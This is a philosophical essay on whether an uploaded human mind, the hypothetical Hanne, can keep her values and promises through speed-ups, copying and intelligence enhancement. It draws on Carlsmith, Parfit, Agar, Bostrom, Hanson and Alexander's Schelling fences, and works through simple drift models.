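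Carlsmith discusses a related view called idealizing subjectivism, on which something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would value it after some process of idealisation, such as learning all the relevant facts or resolving her inconsistencies. The view is attractive because it allows for people being wrong about what they should value even if values don't exist independently of the people who hold them. He objects that many processes could count as idealisation, and they may lead to different values.

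Even two processes that supply exactly the same information can leave a person with different commitments. Suppose Hanne's attachment to the honesty rule is 60 on a scale of 0 to 100, and she keeps the rule as long as it stays above 50. Suppose also that watching a kind lie save somebody from despair halves her attachment, while learning that a friend had lied to her for years raises it by 30 points. If she sees the kind lie first, her attachment falls to 30 and then rises to 60, so she keeps the rule. If she learns of her friend's lies first, it rises to 90 and then falls to 45, so she drops the rule. In both cases she ends up knowing the same things and has made no error in reasoning.

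Carlsmith imagines the extreme case, a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being shows him its ideal world, in which patterns of light bounce between tiny, mirror-like machines, but it can't explain what is good about this world. He would rather make a world of happy puppies, but the being tells him this would be a terrible mistake. He can't tell whether it has understood something precious or has become an alien.

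He considers several ways of choosing the right process. Full information won't settle the matter, because someone who knows every fact still has to decide what to care about when her values conflict. We could use the process that the person currently favours, but people are often torn about that too, and this would make her present opinion about processes immune to correction. We could instead use the process that her idealised self would choose, but that is circular, because we need to know how to idealise her before we can ask. The final self's approval of the process that made her doesn't help much either, because someone who had been brainwashed might approve of the brainwashing.

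An optimist can reply that the better-informed selves might agree with one another. Carlsmith accepts that some agreement is possible, since hardly any of his plausible idealised selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks. If every cleverer Hanne rejected the honesty rule, however she reached her conclusions, that would carry much more weight than one of them rejecting it. The philosopher Dorsey thinks critics and defenders of idealisation have both overlooked how different its roles in a theory can be. Correcting Hanne's mistakes about who said which word is a much more modest job than deciding how much she should love her husband.

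Carlsmith concludes that our idealised selves are advisers, and that we have to choose how far to trust them. This view suits someone unsure of her values better than someone who holds them firmly. A person with no settled view about honesty has little to lose by asking a cleverer self, but Hanne has one and could lose something she thinks worth keeping. She might reasonably let a cleverer copy decide how the honesty rule applies to new situations, but not whether to have the rule.

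### Accepting the change

Neither Hanne needs final authority if changes in values are often acceptable in themselves. Hanson writes on Overcoming Bias that we should accept changes in digital minds' values if they resemble, in style and extent, the changes biological humans would have gone through without digital minds, even if they happen sooner.

This is a reasonable reply to anyone who objects only to the speed. If we would accept our descendants' values in the year 3000, it is hard to see why we should object if a digital culture reaches them next year. History also gives us some reason to accept change. Many people once thought it honourable to kill a man over an insult, and few of us regret that their descendants stopped thinking so. But we judge those changes by the values they produced. People who had kept the old code of honour would probably disapprove of us, so we approve partly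 because our own values changed.

Hanson writes about cultures, and his standard is difficult to apply to one person. Nobody knows what Hanne would have valued after a thousand years of ordinary life, because no one has lived that long. If engineers give her thoughts that no human could have had, there may be no human change to compare hers with. A culture can also change its values without breaking a promise to anyone, but Joris might accept that values change and still mind very much if his wife stopped loving him.

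### Agar's case for staying near the human range

The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement, but in *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) he argues against radical enhancement, which would improve people's abilities far beyond what is currently possible for human beings. His first book defends what he calls species-relativism, the view that members of one species can properly value experiences and ways of living that may have no value for members of another. We value human friendships, careers and sports because we are human. After radical enhancement, we might be unable to value them, and we might not miss them.

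So for Agar, something may have gone wrong even if a cleverer Hanne is content. Suppose she can predict every sentence Joris will say and finds his conversation very boring. She now has plenty of more absorbing ways to spend an evening, and she is perfectly happy. But by the standards of the Hanne who uploaded, she has lost her marriage, and the new pleasures don't make up for it because that Hanne never wanted them.

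Nick Bostrom had defended the opposite view in a 2008 essay, *Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*. He argues that becoming posthuman could be very good for a person, and imagines someone who gradually gains health, intelligence and emotional range and is glad of each change. The title suggests a comparison with growing up. Six-year-olds care intensely about things that no longer matter to them at thirty, but hardly anyone thinks that children should avoid growing up.

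A defender of Agar can answer that childhood prepares us for adulthood. Children live among adults, imitate them and mostly want to become like them, while nobody has grown up among radically enhanced people. Most adults also keep loving the parents they loved as children. This suggests that whether Hanne can still take part in the relationships she wanted to keep is a better test than whether she has changed a great deal.

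Critics can also ask why the limits of our species should matter. If one person in a billion is born with a memory that would count as radical enhancement in anyone else, the boundary looks like an accident of birth. For Hanne, an enhancement's effect on her marriage probably matters more than whether it exceeds human limits. An enhancement well within the human range might make her bored with her husband, Joris, while one far outside it, such as perfect recall of the dialect's verbs, might not affect the marriage at all.

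### When every step is acceptable but the whole journey isn't

Bostrom's gradual version seems to answer the worry about authority, because each Hanne judges only the next, slightly cleverer one, and nobody has to judge a mind far beyond their own. But a thought experiment about Gandhi in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (Alexander, 2012) shows how this can go wrong.

No sum would persuade Gandhi to take a pill that turned him into a murderer. But suppose somebody offers him a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to kill. He accepts, because he would still be a pacifist with 99% of his old reluctance, and he could give the money to charity. Suppose he decides that five pills are the most he can safely take. The man who has to refuse the sixth has only 95% of the original reluctance, so he cares a little less about pacifism and is comfortable with going down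 to 90%. If every version will accept a successor 5 points lower, Gandhi will lose all his reluctance after twenty such stages, or a hundred pills.

The trap depends on the possibility that A approves of B and B approves of C, but A is appalled by C. The steps must also go in the same direction, since random ones would mostly cancel out. The money keeps Gandhi moving in one direction, and new abilities could do the same to Hanne, as in the search for a cleverer copy.

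Alexander suggests that Gandhi fix a stopping point in advance and attach a penalty to passing it. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after Schelling points, which are arbitrary points that take on special value as dividing lines. In his everyday example, he wants to stop playing a computer game at midnight, but ten more minutes always seem harmless. If he sees the choice as stopping now or giving up the only limit he is likely to respect, he has a good reason to go to bed.

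A suitable limit for Hanne would be one that everybody can recognise, such as never exceeding the best working memory any human has had. Agar's critics have a point when they call the human range arbitrary, but that matters less here because an arbitrary limit, like a midnight deadline, can still work if nobody can move it unnoticed.

Hanne will probably see the limit differently once she is smarter. Gandhi at 95% would like to set the same kind of limit at 90%, and a cleverer Hanne may regard hers as a superstition of her stupider self. She will also be better than the original at finding ways around it. The limit doesn't stop her values from changing, and it could leave her resentful and bound by a rule she no longer sees the point of. It therefore works best when she sets it early, while she would still choose it again, and when somebody else can enforce it.

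She could also compare each new version with both the previous one and the first. If values fell on a single scale like Gandhi's, she might allow up to 5 points of change per edit and 20 in total, which would stop the slide at 80. But the edits would have to stop when the original Hanne could no longer understand the new version, even if every change up to then was an improvement.

### Is the broken promise hers?

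Perhaps a Hanne at the end of such a series isn't the person who made the promise. Parfit thinks that what matters in survival is Relation R, which has two parts. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or still having the same desire or character trait. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Over a long life, continuity can last even as the direct links to the distant past fade. If Hanne in year 300 remembers year 250, and Hanne in year 250 remembered year 200, the chain can run back to upload day, even if she remembers nothing about that day in year 300.

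Continuity alone is not enough for most people. Parfit imagines knowing that in two days he will remember only what happens tomorrow. His memories would still be continuous from day to day, but he would have lost every memory of his life up to now, and nearly everyone would regret that. He makes the same point about love, since you could stop loving everyone you now love without any break in continuity.

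Connectedness comes in degrees, and it can fade in an ordinary lifetime. Parfit calls a connection over time strong if it includes at least half as many direct links as normally hold from one day to the next. He says that by this standard he isn't strongly connected to himself twenty years earlier. If half of Hanne's links fade every twenty subjective years, about 3% are left after a subjective century. At 1,000 times human speed, she would stop being strongly connected to the woman who uploaded in a little over a week of Joris's life. This is a rough model, since a person's character may last much longer than her memories. Parfit imagines immortal people whose direct links last about 500 years, and suggests that they would do better to speak of a series of selves than of a single undivided life.

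In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) asks whether a later self starts with a clean slate. He thinks it is more plausible that she does, at least partly, if personal identity consists only of relations such as psychological connectedness. His later book gives the example of a Nobel Peace Prize winner who confesses, at ninety, that he injured a policeman in a drunken fight when he was twenty. He may no longer deserve punishment. By the same reasoning, if Hanne at 900 is barely connected to the woman who married Joris, she may be less bound by that woman's promise than that woman was.

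On Parfit's view, a promise can clearly extend to all the later selves of the person who receives it, because anyone can promise to help somebody else. It is less clear that Hanne could bind her own later selves, since you can arguably commit only yourself. Joris received the promise, so his later selves are the easier case. He is only six months older when Hanne has lived 500 years, he has hardly changed, and he still expects his wife to telephone.

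There are good reasons not to let the later Hanne off so easily:

- Parfit notes that we can choose where one self ends and another begins, and can do so dishonestly. A thief who says that an earlier self robbed the bank this morning deserves no sympathy.
- He also suggests that we may inherit our parents' commitments, in which case later selves could inherit commitments too. If the later Hanne keeps the original's house, savings and reputation, it seems fair that she should take on her promises as well.
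- Still loving Joris would itself be one of the direct links between the two women. A successor who drops every commitment makes herself less connected to the original, and it would be odd if she could escape blame by breaking more promises.

No matter who breaks the promise, the woman who uploaded may also be at fault. Suppose she promised Joris lifelong loyalty and then chose to run at 1,000 times his speed, knowing that within weeks someone hardly connected to her would be answering his calls. She was careless with the promise when she made that choice, and we can blame her for that without deciding whether her distant successor is the same person.

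### What this means for long lives, copies and cleverer minds

These positions often give different verdicts on the same change, depending on which enhancement produced it.

| Position | Very long life | Divergence among copies | Greater intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier self decides | A change that she would reject is a loss, even if it took a thousand years | Each copy must answer to the Hanne of upload day; disagreement among copies isn't a loss in itself | A change whose reasons she can't follow stays suspect |
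| The better-informed self decides | Years of learning add authority; years of pressure from others don't | Copies who know the same facts and still disagree weaken the authority of each | The cleverer self gets the benefit of the doubt, especially if others reach the same view by different routes |
| Change is acceptable | Fine, if slow humans would have changed in similar ways | Also fine, by the same comparison | Unclear once she thinks in ways no human could |
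| Radical enhancement cuts us off (Agar) | A life of thousands of years may already be too far from a human one | Not much of a problem while the copies remain recognisably human | A loss, even if the cleverer self is happy |
| Connectedness matters | Later changes belong less and less to the original | Each copy is close to the original but not responsible for the others | Depends on how many links survive the change |

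Copies show most clearly what Parfit's view adds. Two copies of Hanne started from the same saved state are each as closely connected to the original as she would have been to herself the next day. If one copy later deceives Joris, someone very closely connected to the original has broken the original's promise, but the other copy hasn't broken it and has no more reason to feel guilty than a sister would.

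When a person is made more intelligent, the speed of the change affects the verdict less than one might expect. A Hanne who became much cleverer this afternoon can still remember her wedding perfectly, so by Parfit's measure she may be closer to the original than an unenhanced Hanne who has lived for 500 years. That closeness makes her more responsible for breaking her promise, if she does, but no easier for the original to understand.

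The right judge may also depend on the commitment. For the dictionary, it seems sensible to trust whichever Hanne knows most about the dialect, as long as she still thinks somebody should record it. For the honesty rule, the cleverer Hanne may have found a mistake, but she also gains from being free to deceive people, so the original has good reason to want others to check the argument. Neither Hanne can settle the marriage alone, because she made the promise to Joris. He can release her from it, provided she tells him truthfully how much she has changed.

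## Does it matter which enhancement comes first?

How much Hanne has to tell Joris depends partly on the order of the enhancements. If an engineer makes her smarter in the first week and somebody speeds her up afterwards, she lives through the next thousand years with a smarter mind. If somebody speeds her up first, the engineer works on a woman whose values may already have drifted far from what they were on upload day.

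### The same hardware can run one fast mind or many slow ones

Speed and copying draw on the same supply of computing power. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, probably from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. Ten copies of Hanne, each running at a tenth of her speed, therefore need about as much computing power as one Hanne at full speed.

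Ten copies need ten times as much memory as one, because each needs its own, however slowly it runs. At ordinary speed this hardly matters. Grace explains that slowing an emulation down saves money only until memory costs as much as computing, and Hanson's middle estimate is that this happens at one ten-billionth of human speed. Memory therefore adds only about one ten-billionth to the cost of a copy running at human speed, or a millionth by his highest estimate.

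Hanson has specialised hardware in mind, and on today's chips the trade between speed and copies would be less even. By one rough estimate, a detailed emulation has to keep three to five petabytes of synapse data in fast memory, which takes 10,000 to 40,000 high-end graphics chips. Those chips could already run the mind at up to about five times human speed, so reaching that speed would need few extra chips, while five copies would need five times as many. Much higher speeds would be impossible. Each step of the emulation covers a tenth of a millisecond of brain time, so at 100 times human speed each step would have to finish in one microsecond, about as long as a signal takes to cross the network and back. On this hardware, Hanne's owner would probably speed her up a little first and then start copying her.

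If Hanson's rule holds, the owner can choose freely. Suppose the hardware can produce 1,000 subjective years of labour in one calendar year. The table uses the earlier random walk, with a typical yearly change of 0.1 standard deviations, and the same 1% yearly chance of giving up the honesty rule for good.

| How the owner spends the year | Subjective years per mind | Typical movement of one mind (standard deviations) | Chance that a given mind still keeps the honesty rule |
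|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mind at 1,000 times human speed | 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.004% |
| 10 copies at 100 times | 100 | 1.0 | 37% |
| 100 copies at 10 times | 10 | 0.3 | 90% |
| 1,000 copies at ordinary speed | 1 | 0.1 | 99% |

The single fast mind moves about 32 times (√1,000) as far as a typical copy. The ratio is smaller if something pulls people back towards the average. In the version of the other model where no change is permanent, the fast mind ends up 1.41 standard deviations from her old self and the copy ends up 0.20 away, so the ratio is about seven.

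Copying doesn't reduce every kind of risk. About ten of the thousand copies will have given up the honesty rule by the end of the year. The chance that all thousand still keep it is about one in 23,000, the same as the chance that the lone fast mind does. If the copies decide things by vote, ten dissenters hardly matter, but one of them could still telephone Joris and lie to him.

### Dividing the work

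The copies can match the fast mind's output only on work that can be divided among them. Suppose nineteen of the twenty years of work left on the dictionary can be divided perfectly, but the last year, spent making all the definitions consistent, needs a single mind. One Hanne at 1,000 times human speed finishes everything in 7.3 days but ages twenty years, enough to move 0.45 standard deviations. A thousand copies at ordinary speed finish the divisible part in a week, but then one of them needs another year to finish the rest.

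The last copy needs that long only at ordinary speed. Once the other 999 have stopped, the owner can use their hardware to run her 1,000 times faster, and she finishes in under nine hours. The whole job again takes 7.3 days, but no copy has aged much more than a year, so the typical movement is only 0.10. An owner who can switch between copying and speed gets almost all the benefit of speed with very little drift.

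In practice, the last copy would also have to read the others' work. If reading takes a twentieth as long as the work did, it adds nearly a year to her age and raises her typical movement to 0.14, still less than a third of the lone mind's.

Copies are less suited to work that needs constant consultation. If each of a thousand copies talks to every other copy for one minute a week, each spends almost 17 hours a week in conversation, compared with nine minutes in a group of ten. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a fast mind can do any task at least as well as a comparable group, partly because it doesn't need these conversations. Hanson likewise thinks that a very fast programmer, or a small fast team, might devote a whole subjective life to one piece of software. Redesigning a mind may also need constant consultation, since a change to one part affects the others.

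### Studying the problem before altering anyone

Running Hanne faster or copying her doesn't change how her mind works, so fast or copied people could study how to make a mind smarter before anybody tries it. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon imagines an arms race in which one side is four years ahead, as she says the United States was with the nuclear bomb. If that side gets emulations first and runs them at 1,000 times human speed, they have four thousand subjective years to design safety measures.

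Salamon discusses how to build a safe AI, a related problem because the designers must make a very capable mind without losing control of what it wants. Some futurists imagine a longer study, in which a unified group of emulations holds back everyone else's AI projects and spends billions of subjective years on the design.

A billion years of study would come mostly from running many copies. One mind at 1,000 times human speed would need a million calendar years to complete it. A million copies at that speed would need only one calendar year, but none of them could follow a line of thought for longer than a thousand subjective years.

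It is also unclear how much a million researchers would add. In the discussion attached to *Superintelligence 5*, one reader claims that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The reader blames the way science is organised, because no scientific community can absorb everything its members produce. A physicist replies that the easy discoveries are made first, giving the example of their own work on graphene, where the early experiments were simple and each later one was much harder. If the first reader is right, a lone fast mind would have an advantage because it has no colleagues to keep up with, but on the physicist's account its progress would slow too.

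Fast researchers have one advantage here, which is that experiments on an emulation can run as fast as they do, while a drug trial has to wait for living bodies to respond. Koene (2011) expects that access to every operation of a mind will allow "gradual and tentative modifications", aimed at finding ways to change people's capabilities, and even their reward functions, while they go on behaving in ways that keep them alive. That is a much lower standard than Hanne's, since a woman who no longer loved Joris could still look after herself.

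### Who lives through the four thousand years?

While an uploaded person studies how to enhance a mind without changing its values, her own values can drift. In the random walk model, they typically move 6.3 standard deviations over four thousand subjective years of work, twice as far as over one thousand. By the time she finds the answer, she might no longer have the values she set out to protect.

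Hanne doesn't have to do the research herself, though. Other people could do it while she waits as a saved state. At 1,000 times human speed, they would finish in four calendar years, and Joris would be four years older when she woke up. That's a long separation, though far shorter than the four thousand years the researchers would have lived through. Distant backups would protect her from accidents, but *AGI and Lock-in* notes that somebody could still deliberately destroy them all. The people with access to Hanne's saved state would be the researchers, whose values would have been drifting for those four thousand years.

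The researchers could limit their own drift by working in relays, as scientists do now. If each one started from a saved state, studied for five years, worked for ten and then retired, she would typically drift about 0.39 standard deviations, and the project would spend a third of its time on teaching. Unless the textbooks improved, nobody would understand anything that takes more than five years to learn. The teachers would also pass on their attitudes. If each generation cared slightly less than the last about ordinary marriages, the final generation might protect Hanne's vocabulary more carefully than her love for Joris.

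### Would anyone wait?

To complete a long study in time, researchers also need to be faster than their rivals. Suppose there is a 50% chance each calendar year that a rival releases a profitable but careless enhancement. A study of 4,000 subjective years takes four calendar years at 1,000 times human speed, and has a 6% chance of finishing first. At 10,000 times human speed, it takes about five months, and the chance rises to 76%. But if the rival also becomes ten times faster, the chance falls back to 6%.

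Salamon doesn't think a world of unaltered emulations would be stable, partly because competition could wear away their values. Hanson thinks that by the time there are 1,000 scanned people competing for jobs and 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds, almost all wages will have fallen to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware. He therefore expects people to start altering minds before much study has taken place. He doubts that these early changes would remove any major human capacity, and thinks they are more likely to weaken inclinations, such as those towards art, sex or parenting. An employer might therefore change what Hanne wants well before anyone can make her smarter.

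A central authority could enforce a wait. Shulman argues in *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* that superorganisms of copies could help solve global coordination problems, though their unity could also make them more likely to override human values. A group strong enough to stop everyone else from experimenting could also experiment on anyone it chose.

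Even waiting successfully may only postpone the danger. *Superintelligence 27*, which summarises a later chapter of Bostrom's book, notes that emulations would extend the lead of whoever developed them first and might let that group build AI with little disturbance. Emulation probably reduces the risk of that first transition, but if AI follows, the world goes through a second one, and the overall effect is unclear. Hanne's case is similar, because each stage that prepares for the next also has its own dangers.

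### Could unaltered people solve it at all?

Futurists disagree about whether more time would be enough. Optimists argue that people have already invented so many remarkable things that probably only a lack of time and attention keeps us from achieving most of what is possible. Sceptics reply that many levels of intelligence probably lie above ours, and ask why this particular problem should be easy enough for us to solve.

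The optimists' evidence comes from problems that people did solve, so it can't show how many they can't. But the sceptics' argument also implies that much of modern science should have failed, since people didn't evolve to do quantum mechanics. The study's own progress would provide some evidence too. Continuing would make sense if the researchers could predict the effects of small edits more accurately every century, but if they had made no progress for five hundred years, another five hundred would probably not help much.

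They could also get cleverer researchers without editing anyone's brain, by uploading the most able people alive. But Hanne would then have colleagues whose values differed from hers from the start.

### Small steps with long pauses

A compromise is to start altering people early but pause for a long time after each small step. This proposal comes from the discussion of searching for a cleverer mind by trial and error. The winner of each round gets plenty of time to work out how the next round could do less damage to her values, so a slightly cleverer mind plans each step. The people involved could also stop after a modest improvement and let slightly cleverer minds continue the study that unaltered people couldn't finish.

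Whether long pauses between edits help depends on what happens during them. Suppose a person undergoes ten edits, with nine pauses between them. The first edit has a 10% chance of destroying her honesty rule, and every ten subjective years of study halve the risk of the next edit. While she waits, she has the usual 1% yearly chance of giving up the rule.

| Length of each pause | Chance that the rule survives the ten edits | Chance that it survives the waiting | Chance that it survives both |
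|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 100% | 35% |
| 1 year | 46% | 91% | 42% |
| 3 years | 62% | 76% | 47% |
| 10 years | 81% | 40% | 33% |
| 50 years | 90% | 1% | 1% |

The best pause in this example is about three years, much shorter than the proposal suggests. Fifty-year pauses make the edits very safe, but the 450 years of waiting still destroy the rule.

Hanne can avoid most of the waiting by using copies. After each edit, the operator saves her state and starts a copy, who studies the problem for fifty years and reports back. The operator then applies the next edit to the saved state, which hasn't aged. This removes only the third column's risk from Hanne's own history, raising her chance of keeping the rule to about 90%, as long as the copy's advice is still good after fifty years. Several copies working separately could check one another's advice. If they run at 1,000 times human speed,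 all nine pauses take less than six months of Joris's life.

Pausing between edits can't make the first one safer. With pauses of ten years, the first edit accounts for more than half of the total risk from editing, and the person planning it has no enhancement to help her plan it. This is a good reason to study the problem before editing anyone, even if researchers can't fully solve it, because they would only need to make one small edit fairly safe.

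The pauses also depend on everyone who can make such edits agreeing to the same pace. A rival who skips the pauses finishes ten edits while Hanne is still waiting for her second.

### Could a smarter mind keep its own values steady?

So far, each delay has reduced the danger of quality enhancement. But if a cleverer Hanne would be better at protecting her commitments, delay would leave them less protected in the meantime.

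An unaltered Hanne can notice that she telephones Joris less often, but she can't see which changes in her brain are responsible. Salamon compares the brain to spaghetti code, software so tangled that changing one part affects many others. A much cleverer Hanne might understand her brain well enough to find the patterns that make up her love for Joris. She could then compare them every year with the saved state from upload day and repair whatever had weakened. Unlike a reset, the repair would leave her with everything she had learned since.

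The repairs wouldn't have to be very good. Suppose her commitment receives the usual random push each year and she then starts the next year by removing a fraction *c* of her total distance from the original. Over a long life, her typical distance settles at

0.1/√(1−(1−c)²)

If she removes 10% of the accumulated drift in her values each year, they will typically be 0.23 standard deviations from where they started, however long she lives. If she removes only 1%, the distance is 0.71. Without repairs, her values would typically move 3.2 standard deviations in a thousand years and keep moving.

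Such protection could be worth an immediate loss. Suppose the edit that gives her this ability also immediately shifts her commitments by one standard deviation, and she can't repair that shift. If she repairs 10% of her other accumulated drift each year, she stays about 1.03 standard deviations from her commitments on upload day. An unedited Hanne typically drifts that far in about 105 subjective years. At 1,000 times human speed, that takes 38 calendar days, so the edit is the safer choice if she will run that fast for years. A copy who expects to run for one year at ordinary speed has nothing to gain from it.

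The edit does the most good before a long, fast life. Afterward, drift that she can't trace back to a saved state may be permanent. But repairs preserve whichever state she chooses as the standard. If the edit has made her indifferent to Joris, she may choose her new state, and the repairs would then reliably keep her indifferent to him. She would do better to commit to her upload-day state before the edit and give someone else the power to check which standard she is using. She would also have to exempt the changes she endorses, or the repairs would undo those too.

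A more basic difficulty is that Hanne needs a theory of how brains hold values to repair one without disturbing the rest of her mind, and the engineer needs much the same theory to make her cleverer safely. If unaltered people can discover it, they could use it to build repairs for an unaltered Hanne, who wouldn't have to become cleverer to keep her values steady. If they can't, the engineer has to make the first edit without it. Early quality enhancement therefore has a special advantage only if the theory is too hard for unaltered people but within reach of somebody slightly cleverer, and nobody can know that before trying.
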